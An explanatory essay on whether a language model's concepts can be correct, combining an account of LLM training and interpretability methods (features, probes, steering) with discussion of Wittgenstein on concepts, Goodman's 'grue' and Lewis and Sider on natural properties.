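# Can a language model's concepts be judged correct, or only understood given its circumstances?

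## What does it mean to ask whether a model's concepts are correct?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. To do this well, it has to distinguish cities from countries, polite requests from dangerous ones, and jokes from statements of fact. A concept is a way of grouping things that a person or a system uses in judging, inferring and acting. People acquire their concepts by growing up with bodies and among other people, while language models acquire theirs from written text and further training by developers. It would therefore be surprising if the two sets of concepts matched everywhere. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that they don't. In their view, a machine's concept of sentiment, or of high-quality code, already differs from the human one.

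When a model's concept differs from ours, either one might be mistaken. It is also possible that concepts can't be correct or mistaken, and that we can only explain why the model's training led it to sort things as it does.

### How developers make a language model

A small program called a tokenizer first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of SmolLM3, a small open model, has about 128,000 entries, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The model itself is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units (neurons) joined by connections of adjustable strength (weights). The network takes the numbers that stand for the tokens as input, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the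 final output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Pre-training sets a network's weights. Developers feed the network a stretch of text and compare its prediction with the token that comes next. *RLP* (2025) describes next-token prediction as the standard objective of pre-training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example "The best pet is a". If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and the text continues with "dog", the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.7. If the network had given "dog" only 0.01, the penalty would have been about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats on more text. The network forms whatever categories it has as training lowers the penalty, since nobody writes a category of dogs or pets into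 the program.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do as a user asks. Post-training changes this, usually through several methods in turn. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on pairs of prompts and suitable responses. They can also use human ratings in reinforcement learning, which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the others. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. For mathematics and computer code, where answers can often be checked, developers can replace a reward model trained on human preferences with what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a deterministic, rule-based verifier.

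Developers of the most advanced models publish little about these stages, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate versions of their models for the whole process. They pre-trained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 billion (for the smaller model) or 100 billion (for the larger) to prepare them for long documents. They then fine-tuned the models on instructions, trained them on preferences and used reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts the post-training data for this family of models at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pre-training figure. Although this share is small, it is mainly in post-training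 that people tell the model directly which answers they want.

A model's circumstances are the general facts about what it learns from, how developers train it, what they train it to do and how people use it.

### What researchers look at inside a model

While a model processes text, every neuron takes a numerical value, its activation, and the pattern of these values is the model's internal activity. A representation is an internal state that tracks something and that the model uses in its computation. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the word "bank". The model starts with a general-purpose set of numbers for the word, and later layers revise them if "water", "mud" and "fish" occur nearby. The revised state tracks that the text is about a river, and it changes which words the model predicts next.

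The activations in one layer form a list of numbers, so they pick out a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A feature is a pattern in these activations, most often a direction in the space, that researchers treat as one unit of representation. If a layer had only two neurons, with activations (3, 1), and a feature lay along the direction (0.6, 0.8), we would calculate how strongly the feature is active by multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the results: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the calculation is the same.

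The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a few active features. Beckmann and Queloz report that the feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it, and that it reached its highest values only when the bridge was in the input. The second finding is needed to show that the feature is specific to the bridge, because a feature for famous landmarks in general would also have responded to it.

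Researchers can also choose a property and train a probe to read it from a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier or, for a numerical property, a simple formula. Gurnee and Tegmark, for instance, used probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the model Llama-2. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point, as do Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may even learn to work out the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers therefore also train the same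 kind of probe on random labels, and if it does almost as well on those, its success on the real property is little evidence about the model.

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's activity and see how the output changes. Steering does this by changing the model's internal activity along the feature's direction. In the two-neuron example, adding five times the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns (3, 1) into (6, 5) and raises the feature's strength from 2.6 to 7.6. Removing the feature instead leaves (1.44, −1.08) and a strength of zero. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". An effect like this is evidence that the feature influences the output, but it does not fully explain the mechanism because, as Barez and colleagues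 warn, one intervention can disturb several features at once, and the same concept may have other, undiscovered representations elsewhere in the model.

### What counts as a concept of a model

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts and that need not have a natural human description. This definition is a useful starting point, because one limited to categories with human names would exclude the cases where models and people differ. But it is a little too broad here, since a unit of information could recur in a model's activity without ever affecting what the model does.

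Here, a model's "concept" is a category that the model demonstrably uses. The bridge feature qualifies because steering shows that the model uses it. A property that a probe can read is a good candidate for further tests, but it does not yet qualify because the probe does not show that the model uses it. This definition does not imply that the model is conscious. Whether a model's internal states mean anything, in the way that a word does, is a separate dispute.

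### Truth, application and the concept itself

People once called the whale a fish, and the case helps to separate three questions that are easy to run together. Imagine a sailor who means by "fish" any animal that lives in the sea and swims with fins. He reports that the whale beside his ship is thirty metres long, and it is in fact twenty. His statement is false, but he has recognised the whale as a whale and there is nothing the matter with his concepts. He has only measured badly. At dusk he points to an upturned hull and calls it a fish. This time he has misapplied his concept by its own standard, since a hull does not swim. (His statement is false too. Misapplying a concept in a plain assertion normally makes the assertion false, but as the measurement shows, a statement can be false without any misapplication.)

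Suppose a man counts as a fish any animal that lives in the sea and swims with fins. By that standard, he is right to call a whale a fish. A zoologist whose concept of fish excludes mammals would be wrong to call it one, because whales breathe air and suckle their young. The two could agree on every observation of the whale and still classify it differently. They would then disagree only about whether to have a concept that groups the whale with the cod or one that groups it with the cow. This is a question about whether a concept is correct. It is much less clear what would answer it, or whether anything would, than it is for the questions of whether someone has observed the whale accurately or applied their own concept correctly.

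The example depends on what the sailor's standard is. If he had meant by "fish" whatever kind of animal cod and herring really belong to, the whale would not have been a fish even by his own standard. He would have misapplied his concept, and the example would not show a difference between two concepts. So we need to know the standard for a concept before we can say which kind of mistake someone has made, and with language models that standard is often the hardest thing to establish.

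Suppose a model's output states that whales are fish. The model may have the zoologist's concept of fish but false information, for example that whales have gills. It may have the right information but misapply the concept here, perhaps because of an odd prompt. Or it may have a broader category, closer to the sailor's. Further questions would help distinguish these cases. A model with the broader category should also classify dolphins as fish, even while correctly describing them as breathing air.

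Beckmann and Queloz treat the steered Claude's claim to be a bridge as a misapplication of a concept. They think it bears on whether models have concepts in a fuller sense, one that requires a difference between correct and incorrect use. The case does not bear on whether the Golden Gate Bridge is worth having a concept of.

The name we give a model's concept can make a different concept look like a mistaken one. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activation correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of sentences in a standard test collection, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Under that name, the model looks wrong wherever the unit disagrees with human raters. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the unit's category its own name, because it is a machine concept that partly overlaps with a human one. The same disagreements may then be correct applications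 of a different concept. The activations are the same in both descriptions, so we have to decide which concept the unit has before we can count its errors.

### Judging a concept and finding it intelligible

A concept is intelligible if we can see why someone in those circumstances would sort things that way. We can easily see why the sailor groups whales with fish, since he meets whales and cod in the same water, sees them from above and hunts both from a boat. We can still think the zoologist has the better concept. A concept can also be good without being intelligible to us, since a model might have a category that predicts text very well even though no human can see what its members have in common.

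We can fairly easily explain part of why a model has the concepts it has. Beckmann and Queloz observe that a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if the distinction improves its predictions, and will never learn a distinction that doesn't affect those predictions. But people who agree on this explanation can disagree about whether it shows that a concept is a good one.

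On one view, concepts can be correct because some ways of sorting follow real divisions in the world. The zoologist, who classes whales as mammals, then has a better concept than the sailor, who classes them as fish, because mammals share many features besides the ones we use to recognise them. A model that grouped whales with cod would also have the worse concept, even if the grouping helped it predict well. The opposing view draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that no concepts are simply the correct ones. On this view, the sailor and the zoologist sort differently because they have different lives and concerns, and a model's circumstances are different again. Once we understand how each came to sort as it does, there is no further question of whether any of them is right.

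A position between these is that we can judge a concept, but only relative to circumstances. A category of fish that includes whales may be good for someone who hunts at sea but bad for someone who studies anatomy. Likewise, the sentiment neuron's category may be good for predicting text but bad for finding out whether a customer is angry.

Those who think concepts can be correct need to explain what it means for a concept to fit the world, beyond matching how we already sort things. Those who think concepts can only be understood need to explain why people so often seem to improve theirs, as zoologists apparently did when they stopped classing whales as fish. Those who judge concepts relative to a purpose need to explain whose purposes count, which is harder for models than for sailors. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, its developers want a helpful assistant, and a user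 may want something else, so the same concept could be good for one purpose and bad for another.

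## Why did Wittgenstein deny that any concepts are simply the correct ones?

In his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) argued that any possible language must share a logical structure with the world it describes. He gradually gave up this view after 1929, according to the Wittgenstein scholar Hacker in *Wittgenstein's Anthropological and Ethnological Approach*. He came to think that people make concepts, much as they make tools, and that having a concept means having mastered a technique of using a word. This is narrower than the definition of a concept as a way of sorting things, which need not involve words, but most of his examples concern how people sort, measure and count.

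Wittgenstein's remark about correct concepts is in Part II, section xii of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), numbered §§365–366 in newer editions. He asks whether, if facts of nature explain why we form the concepts we do, we should study nature instead of the use of words. He answers that he is interested in how concepts correspond to very general facts of nature, but not in those facts as causes of our concepts. He says he is not doing natural science or even natural history, since he can also invent a natural history for his purposes.

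Some people believe that certain concepts are "absolutely the correct ones", and that people with different concepts have failed to realise something that we realise. Wittgenstein asks anyone who believes this to imagine that some very general facts of nature are different. They will then understand, he says, how people might form concepts other than the usual ones.

### What Wittgenstein asks us to imagine

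In §142 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein points out that weighing cheese to set its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. A customer might pay for 500 grams and arrive home with 300. People who lived with such cheese might sell it by the lump, and we would not think they had overlooked the advantages of weighing. We rarely mention that cheese keeps its weight from the shop to the kitchen, because nearly everything we buy does.

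In a harder case, from the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines people who stack wood in piles of varying height and charge for the area of ground that a pile covers. A pile two metres high costs the same as a pile one metre high on the same area, although it contains twice as much wood. We might try to correct these people by spreading the logs of a small pile over more ground. Wittgenstein thinks they might simply agree that there was now a lot of wood and that it cost more. We would then have to say that they don't mean the same thing by "a lot of wood" as we do.

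We may not understand the wood sellers as well as we seem to. Does a plank become more wood when someone lays it flat? Can a man carry home more wood than he could lift? Riegelnik's *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers* reports Barry Stroud's argument that these people become less intelligible the more we project our own categories into what they say and do. Stroud took Wittgenstein to be trying to avoid two positions. The first, which Stroud associated with the logician Gottlob Frege, is that the wood sellers would have to be insane. The second is that people could count and calculate in quite different ways merely by adopting different conventions. Stroud's view remains in dispute, and Riegelnik contrasts it with the philosopher Canfield's criticism of it.

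The wood sellers are harder to understand than the cheese sellers because Wittgenstein changes so little about their circumstances. Their wood behaves like ours. If we add that wood is plentiful where they live, that ground is scarce, and that a buyer pays for the right to clear a plot, their prices make sense, but they are no longer measuring the quantity of wood. Adding these circumstances changes which concept we think they have.

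In other examples, Wittgenstein keeps nature the same and imagines different people. He suggests in *Zettel*, a collection of remarks that he cut from his typescripts, that a quite different education could be the basis of quite different concepts (§§387–388). People brought up that way would live differently and would not be interested in what interests us. A few remarks earlier, he describes a tribe with two concepts where we have only pain. The tribe applies one where there is a visible injury, and responds with care and pity. It applies the other to stomach-ache, for example, and mocks anyone who complains of it. Wittgenstein asks whether the similarity between the two is important to the tribe, not just whether they have noticed it. We notice many similarities ourselves without having a concept for each.

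### A hypothesis, a standard or a clearer view

One could reply to the cheese example that people whose cheese behaves differently would need different concepts, but ours could still be the correct ones for the world as it is. Whether this reply counts against Wittgenstein depends on what he was claiming.

Wittgenstein can use an invented tribe to show that we would understand people who had other concepts. He says explicitly that he is not offering a causal hypothesis that people would form different concepts if the facts were different. Such a hypothesis would need evidence about how communities actually came by their concepts, which an invented tribe cannot supply. Hacker makes this point about arithmetic. Wittgenstein did not need to describe how the Egyptians or the Greeks calculated to show that other arithmetical concepts are intelligible, because he could make up a method of counting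 that served just as well.

Concepts might instead be correct only relative to the circumstances in which people use them. Pricing cheese by weight would then be correct for us and incorrect where lumps of cheese swell overnight. Hertzberg (2007), in *Very General Facts of Nature*, grants that Wittgenstein's wording suggests this, since someone who denies that concepts are absolutely correct seems to allow that they are correct in some weaker way. On this reading, philosophers would judge concepts, and Wittgenstein would be reminding them to consider the circumstances first.

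Hertzberg rejects the relative reading. He starts from Wittgenstein's view that the purpose of philosophy is to give a clear picture of how people use language in various contexts. On that view, it isn't a philosopher's job to judge whether a community's concepts make sense. This argument alone shows only that the relative reading fits badly with the rest of Wittgenstein's later work, so Hertzberg also needs an argument about concepts.

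Hertzberg draws on §320 of *Zettel*, where Wittgenstein compares rules of cookery with rules of grammar. By "grammar" Wittgenstein means all the rules for using words, including those that settle what counts as a fish or a metre. Cookery aims at food that is good to eat, and we can describe that aim without mentioning the rules of cookery. If a recipe tells us to boil an egg for an hour, we can taste the result and conclude that the rule is bad. Speaking has no aim of this kind. Just as someone who follows rules other than those of chess is playing another game rather than playing chess badly, someone who follows other rules of grammar is speaking of something else rather than saying something wrong. Hertzberg concludes that we have no independent standard for checking a vocabulary.

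He adds that people can misclassify something only if they already have a way of classifying it. In his view, calling a whale a fish became an error only when people adopted a new way of classifying animals. But, as the example of the sailor showed, whether he is right depends on what people meant by "fish" beforehand, which is partly a question of history. If they meant whatever kind of animal cod and herring really belong to, they were already wrong to call a whale a fish.

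If there is no outside standard for judging concepts, we also cannot conclude that a community's way of speaking is nonsense. Hertzberg says that when our description of how people use their words is unintelligible, the fault is in the description rather than the speakers. We have probably left out something about how they live.

On his own reading, a concept has what he calls an internal relation to the life in which people use it, meaning that we can't fully say what the concept is while leaving that life out. We therefore look at circumstances to see which concept it is, not to find a standard it could meet or fail to meet. For example, we couldn't tell whether the wood sellers were measuring wood or renting out ground until we had filled in more of their lives.

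Hertzberg is less sure about the text than this argument might suggest. He would rather translate "schlechtweg die richtigen", the German behind "absolutely the correct ones", as "simply the correct ones", or correct, full stop. On this translation, Wittgenstein may have meant that whether a concept is correct depends on the situation in which people use it, which is the relative reading again. Or he may have meant that asking whether a concept is correct makes sense only in a context where someone has a reason to ask. For example, a museum curator arranging a display of sea animals can sensibly ask whether "fish" is the right heading for the case with the whale in it. But if someone asks whether "fish" is a correct concept when the answer would not affect anything in view, it is hard to know what they want to be told.

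Hertzberg finds the thought about the question more natural and the thought about situations problematic, but he admits that §366 as a whole does not seem to allow the more natural reading. He wonders whether Wittgenstein was conflating the two, and finds no obvious answer. The version of the essay published in a book, *Very General Facts of Nature* (2022), quotes a newer translation of the remark, which also has "absolutely".

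The end of §366 gives Hertzberg some support. Wittgenstein says that someone who imagines different facts will find other concepts intelligible. He doesn't say those concepts would be correct in the imagined world, as we would expect if he thought circumstances make concepts correct. But the relative reading still explains the word "absolutely" better. Hertzberg's interpretation is probably the better guide to Wittgenstein's later philosophy as a whole, but §366 alone does not establish it.

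### Facts about the surroundings

According to Hertzberg, concepts depend on general facts both about the surroundings in which people use words and about the people themselves.

We notice the circumstances a concept depends on when we imagine them changing. In §80 of the *Investigations*, someone goes to fetch a chair and it vanishes. A few moments later he can see and touch it, and then it seems to vanish again. We have no rule for whether to call this thing a chair. Wittgenstein thinks the word "chair" still has a meaning, and we can use it without such a rule because chairs don't behave like this.

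Wittgenstein's last notes, published as *On Certainty*, describe a scene in which cattle stand on their heads, laugh and speak. Wittgenstein asks whether he was right to say "I know that that's a house" before this happened, and what "true" and "false" would now mean. Hertzberg thinks he should have asked what cows are any more. We don't know whether we would still call the animal a cow, or even what it would be for a cow to laugh. Hertzberg denies that our concepts will always supply a correct description whatever happens, as philosophers have often assumed, because a concept is not a measuring stick we could hold up against any possible world.

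Wittgenstein thought similarly about arithmetic, according to *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on his later philosophy of mathematics. Suppose we put two pebbles with three others and counted sometimes five, sometimes six and sometimes four. We would conclude that pebbles are no good for teaching addition, not that 2 + 3 = 5 is false, and would try fruit or pencils. If everything behaved as the pebbles did, the practice of adding could never have started, and the equation would be a string of symbols whose truth did not matter.

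Wittgenstein says only that weighing cheese would lose its point if the relevant facts changed, which leaves open that people might go on doing it pointlessly. Hertzberg goes further, arguing that the shopkeeper would no longer be weighing the cheese, because we can hardly separate what he is doing from why he is doing it. If the procedure had no point, there would be no correct or incorrect way of carrying it out, unless it belonged to some other practice, such as a ritual.

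This seems too strong if only the cheese has changed. The brass weights are still steady, and a second set of scales would give the same reading at the same moment. The shopkeeper could misread the dial, and a colleague could correct him. He would be weighing the cheese properly, though for no good reason. But if the weights, the scales and everything else swelled and shrank too, there would be no reading for anyone to get right, and Hertzberg is convincing when he says that the concept of weight would then have no application at all. Similarly, Hacker (2015) claims in *Forms of Life* that people who always got different lengths when they measured the same things with rulers would soon have no practice of measuring at all.

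So a practice can continue after it loses its point, but not if its users no longer agree on any of their results. This difference matters because Hacker and Hertzberg describe the role of circumstances differently. Hacker holds that concepts depend on general facts for their use and usefulness, but not for their correctness. This fits the case where only the cheese changes, since the shopkeeper keeps his concept and loses his reason for applying it. Hertzberg complains that Wittgenstein sometimes wrote as if the importance of a practice lay outside its meaning. His complaint is strongest in the case where everything changes, because people would then have lost the concept of weight itself, and not only its usefulness.

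### Facts about the people who speak

Most of Hertzberg's essay is about the other kind of dependence, especially how people learn to speak. He starts from an account by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, which he thinks many readers of Wittgenstein share. In this account, a learner sees some red things, hears the word "red", and after training finds it natural to apply the word to further cases. Nothing about the examples forces her to apply it as we do, but she does, and people can share a language because they are alike in this respect.

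Hertzberg accepts much of this but thinks it explains only how we learn to recognise things and name them correctly. Colour words fit the account well, but "intention" does not, because there is no particular inner state that a child learns to recognise and label. She learns to say what she is going to do, and finds that other people then expect her to do it. If she says she will tidy her room and then wanders off, they complain. A learner drilled only to produce the same words as everyone else in the same situations would not know what it is to have something to say.

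Pain is Hertzberg's best example of how a concept grows out of what people already do. A child hurts himself and cries. Adults comfort him and teach him exclamations, and later sentences, which he comes to use in place of crying. Two general facts make this possible: hurt children cry, and adults respond to them. Wittgenstein imagined a case where the first did not hold. *Wittgenstein's grammar*, by Moyal-Sharrock, quotes a lecture in which he reportedly said that we could not teach the word "pain" to a child who looked radiant when hurt and shrieked for no apparent reason.

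Hertzberg finds Wittgenstein's 1937 notes on the concept of a cause less successful. Wittgenstein observed that people react to causes before they reason about them, for example by following a string to see who is pulling it. Hertzberg agrees that such reactions matter, and gives the example of removing a pebble from one's shoe. But a person could do this alone. Unlike the story about pain, which includes other people from the start, this one doesn't explain how anyone came to talk about causes, ask about them or point them out.

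Speakers can therefore differ even when their surroundings are the same. The tribe with two concepts of pain has the same injuries and stomach-aches as we do, and differs from us only in how its members respond to one another. Likewise, two learners could apply the same words to the same objects and still differ in what they go on to do with those words. This matters when we ask what takes the place of upbringing in a language model.

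### Is grammar answerable to reality?

Hacker concludes from Wittgenstein's later work that no concepts are absolutely correct, just as no instruments are. Some concepts are more useful than others, and some are indispensable to beings like us in a world like ours. But grammar, he writes, "owes no homage to reality". Philosophers call this doctrine the autonomy of grammar.

Wittgenstein's denial rests on a distinction between two types of rule. Rules for boiling an egg are means-ends rules. They tell us how to get a result, and whether they work depends on the laws of nature. The rule that a bishop moves diagonally is constitutive, which means that it is part of what makes a piece a bishop, and no experiment could show it to be mistaken. Hacker treats "red is darker than pink" as a constitutive rule too, although it looks like a fact about colours. If we know that one curtain is red and another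 is pink, the rule lets us infer without looking that the first is darker. We could adopt a rule that made "red is lighter than pink" correct, but that would give the words new meanings without revealing anything about red.

Hacker treats scientific definitions in the same way. Chemists discovered that pure water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. If they then refuse to call anything else "pure water", they have turned their discovery into a rule for using the expression, and they made this rule rather than discovering it.

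Wittgenstein himself called the rules of grammar "arbitrary." Hacker uses the word to mean that the rules are neither right nor wrong relative to how things are, not that we could change them on a whim or that any others would do as well. Wittgenstein's argument, which Moyal-Sharrock also cites, is that to justify a rule of grammar by the facts, we would have to describe the facts, and our description would already follow the rule. For example, to justify the rule that nothing can be red and green all over, we would have to say what the world would be like if something were both, but the rule excludes that description as nonsense.

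The argument is persuasive for colours but less so for whales. The sailor and the zoologist share enough words to describe the animal without first deciding whether to call it a fish, and they can then compare what each concept of fish allows them to predict. Wittgenstein's argument shows that we can't step outside all our concepts at once to compare them with the world, but it doesn't rule out comparing two concepts with the help of a third. Wittgenstein disagrees with those who believe in naturalness (the supposed property of concepts that follow real divisions in the world) about whether such a comparison could ever favour one concept regardless of anyone's circumstances.

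Moyal-Sharrock objects to Hacker from within Wittgenstein's philosophy. She agrees that grammar is not accountable to reality, but thinks it owes reality "some homage". She bases her argument on a distinction between thin and thick grammar. Thin grammar consists of rules that don't depend on facts, such as "2 + 2 = 4" or "A rod has a length". Thick grammar consists of rules rooted in the facts of human life, such as "Human beings need nourishment". She counts such a sentence as a rule because we don't normally treat it as a claim that might turn out false, and we rely on it whenever we talk about hunger or famine.

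She reconciles thick grammar with autonomy by separating causes from grounds. Our lifelong experience of having bodies causes us to treat "I have a body" as beyond question, but it is not our ground for doing so, since none of us got there by weighing evidence. Facts therefore shape the rules without justifying them. Hacker could accept much of this, because he too says that forming concepts depends on regularities in nature and human behaviour. The two disagree mainly about how much of what looks like factual knowledge belongs to grammar.

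One of Moyal-Sharrock's examples is a problem for her view. She lists "Human beings can go to the moon" as a rule that started as news and hardened with time and repetition. But when Wittgenstein wrote *On Certainty*, around 1950, one of his examples of something we are all sure of was that nobody can get to the moon. By her standard, that certainty looks like a rule of grammar too. Yet the first landing showed that it was false, rather than just prompting people to adopt a new rule. So at least some thick rules seem to be answerable to the facts, even if nobody had thought of testing them.

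Arithmetic gives another reason to question the word "arbitrary." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child learning that 3 × 3 = 9. She counts nine squares in three groups of three, but a few days later she lets the groups overlap, so that some squares belong to more than one group, and counts seven. No list of instructions could exclude every such misunderstanding, but nearly everyone who receives the training happens to arrange the squares in the usual way. In lectures in 1939, Wittgenstein compared what happens next to building a road across a moor along the route most people already walk. There is no right or wrong way until the road is built.

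On this account, the rule "3 × 3 = 9" is a regularity that people have "hardened" into a standard. Mark Steiner, a commentator discussed in the encyclopedia, concludes that people could have done without such rules but could not have laid down different ones. If Steiner is right, Wittgenstein's denial has less force for arithmetic than for the concepts of pain or wood. We would still have no reason to call our rules correct in the sense of matching a realm of numbers, but there would be no alternative rules for the same job.

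### What is left to criticise

Hertzberg's claim that an unintelligible description is always the fault of the person who gives it still leaves some room for criticism. People can hold false beliefs, misapply a concept by its own standard, or have concepts that serve them badly. Wittgenstein contrasts cookery with speaking as a whole, which has no single end, but many particular uses of words do have one. Doctors, for example, sort patients by illness to treat them. If a diagnosis groups together two kinds of patients, and the drug that cures one kind kills the other, doctors have as good a reason to drop that diagnosis as a cook has to drop a bad recipe.

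Hacker would call such a diagnosis less useful but not incorrect. When a concept has a definite purpose and fails to serve it, it is hard to see what difference the choice of word makes. Hertzberg's remark that the question of correctness needs a context also suggests this, since a hospital provides such a context. The relative reading may be wrong about what Wittgenstein meant and still be a reasonable view of concepts that people have for a purpose.

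Concepts that belong to a scientific theory are more of a problem for Wittgenstein. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by saying that a substance called phlogiston escaped from whatever burned. They had standards for applying the word, and we can easily understand why they used it. Later chemists gave it up because there is no such substance. Hacker himself mentions phlogiston in *Forms of Life* as an example of a term that falls out of use when its theory is refuted. Wittgenstein's opponent says that people with the wrong concepts have failed to realise something that others have realised, and this was surely true of the chemists who believed in phlogiston.

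A defender of Wittgenstein can answer that the theory was false and that the concept merely turned out to apply to nothing. We can still use the concept of phlogiston to say that there isn't any. But this answer separates the concept from what chemists wanted it for, and Hertzberg has argued that we can't understand a concept apart from its place in people's lives. Chemists used the concept of phlogiston to explain why things burn, and their explanation was wrong. Wittgenstein's remark is compatible with this, since one can deny that any concepts are simply the correct ones and still think that some of them rest on a mistake.

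## Are some ways of dividing up the world better whatever one's circumstances?

Chemists who believed in phlogiston said false things about burning, so critics could reject their claims without deciding whether the concept itself was at fault. To tell whether a concept can be at fault on its own, we need an example of people who use a strange concept without saying anything false. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) invented the standard example, the predicate "grue".

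### Grue and the emeralds

Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* gives Goodman's definition of "grue", which uses a chosen time t in the future. Something is grue exactly if it is either green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t.

Call something grue if it is green and was first examined before 2030, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green and was examined before 2030, so every one is also grue. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the first generalisation predicts that an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

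A green stone examined in 2029 is still grue if it is still green in 2031, so no emerald has to change colour to stay grue. The two generalisations differ only about stones that nobody has examined by 2030.

Goodman argued that whether a concept seems artificial depends on which concepts we start with. "Grue" can seem artificial to us because its definition mentions a date and joins two colours with "or". Let "bleen" apply to whatever is blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would take those words as basic, and would have to define our word "green" as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t".

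Waiting won't settle the matter either. If the miner's emerald turns out green, "all emeralds are grue" is false, but this doesn't show that the concept is faulty, since its users will correctly call the new stone bleen. And for every later date, another concept like grue fits everything seen up to then. Eklund calls such predicates grue-like, and adds that some might be too strange for us to learn in practice.

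Goodman held that when two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, we should accept the one whose predicates are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more in successful predictions. People have used "green" in a great many such predictions and "grue" in hardly any. This gives us the right answer about emeralds, but a community that had always made its predictions with "grue" would have the same right to expect blue emeralds in 2031. Entrenchment therefore cannot make a concept correct whatever one's circumstances. A language model also acquires entrenched predicates easily, because it learns from text in which people have already used "green" millions of times.

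The philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) looked to biology instead. He thought we are born with standards of similarity, so that a green thing looks more like another green thing than like a blue one before we have any words for colours. Animals whose standards gave them wrong expectations about food and predators tended to die young, so the survivors' standards fit the world fairly well. Science can then improve on these standards. For example, physics gives colour very little importance, even though it matters to an animal looking for ripe fruit.

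Quine's answer connects our concepts to the world and not only to our habits. But natural selection can test standards of similarity only on what has already happened. An ancestor with an inborn sense of grue, with the change set for 2030, would have picked the same berries as her neighbours and had as many children. Quine knew that his appeal to Darwin relied on induction, and he didn't mind, because he didn't think philosophers could justify science from outside it. Training a language model has the same limit, because two concepts that lead to the same predictions on all the training text incur the same penalty for wrong predictions.

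### Could people believe only truths and still miss something?

David Lewis (1941–2001) held that the difference between green and grue is in the world. On his view, every collection of things, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property, such as being an electron or a teaspoon. Only a few properties are perfectly natural, and electric charge is a good candidate. The laws of nature are about these properties, and things that share one really are alike. Other properties are more natural the more simply we could define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

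We can define green in terms of grue or grue in terms of green, which is Goodman's symmetry. Defining both in terms of physics would break the symmetry, because the definition of green would be shorter. Someone who predicts with "green" is then following a similarity that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it.

Theodore Sider, who has extended Lewis's view, argues for it with an imaginary universe full of fluid, red on one side of a flat boundary and blue on the other. The people who live there have no words for red and blue. Instead, they have one word for everything to the left of a different plane, which crosses the boundary at an angle, and another for everything to its right. They always apply these words correctly, so all their beliefs are true. Yet Sider thinks it is almost impossible not to feel that they have got something wrong, because they divide their universe where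 nothing changes instead of where red meets blue. Since none of their beliefs is false, the fault must be in their concepts, and a concept can have this fault only if the world has divisions that the concept can fail to match.

A follower of Wittgenstein would ask why these people drew the line there. If it separates the territories of two clans, they have a good reason for it, and we would no longer say that they had missed anything by having words for the two sides. Sider can grant this and still say that they lack a further concept they ought to have. But the "ought" is hard to explain if nothing they do goes badly because they lack it. The story also describes the fluid in our colour words before introducing theirs, which makes their line look arbitrary from the start.

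Dasgupta turns this difficulty into a general objection in *Realism and the Absence of Value*. Even if some properties are natural, we still need a reason to prefer concepts that match them. He calls this the "problem of missing value". It arises because Goodman's trick also works on the word "natural". Call some properties "shmatural", where these stand to the natural ones as grue and bleen stand to green and blue. When we tell people who say "grue" that our concept is natural, they can agree and point out that theirs is shmatural. We can't reply that naturalness is itself a natural property while shmaturalness is not, because they were asking why being natural matters at all. Dasgupta considers several other answers and rejects them all. He thinks this suggests returning to something like Goodman's view, on which the world is a "structureless mess" and the categories are ours.

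Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, replies that this is really a challenge about objectivity. The rival speakers could have a family of twisted concepts, including "shmvalue", which theories about shmatural properties have. Sider argues that, if we understand objectivity properly, the existence of this family does not make the facts we state with our own concepts less objective, even though it seems to.

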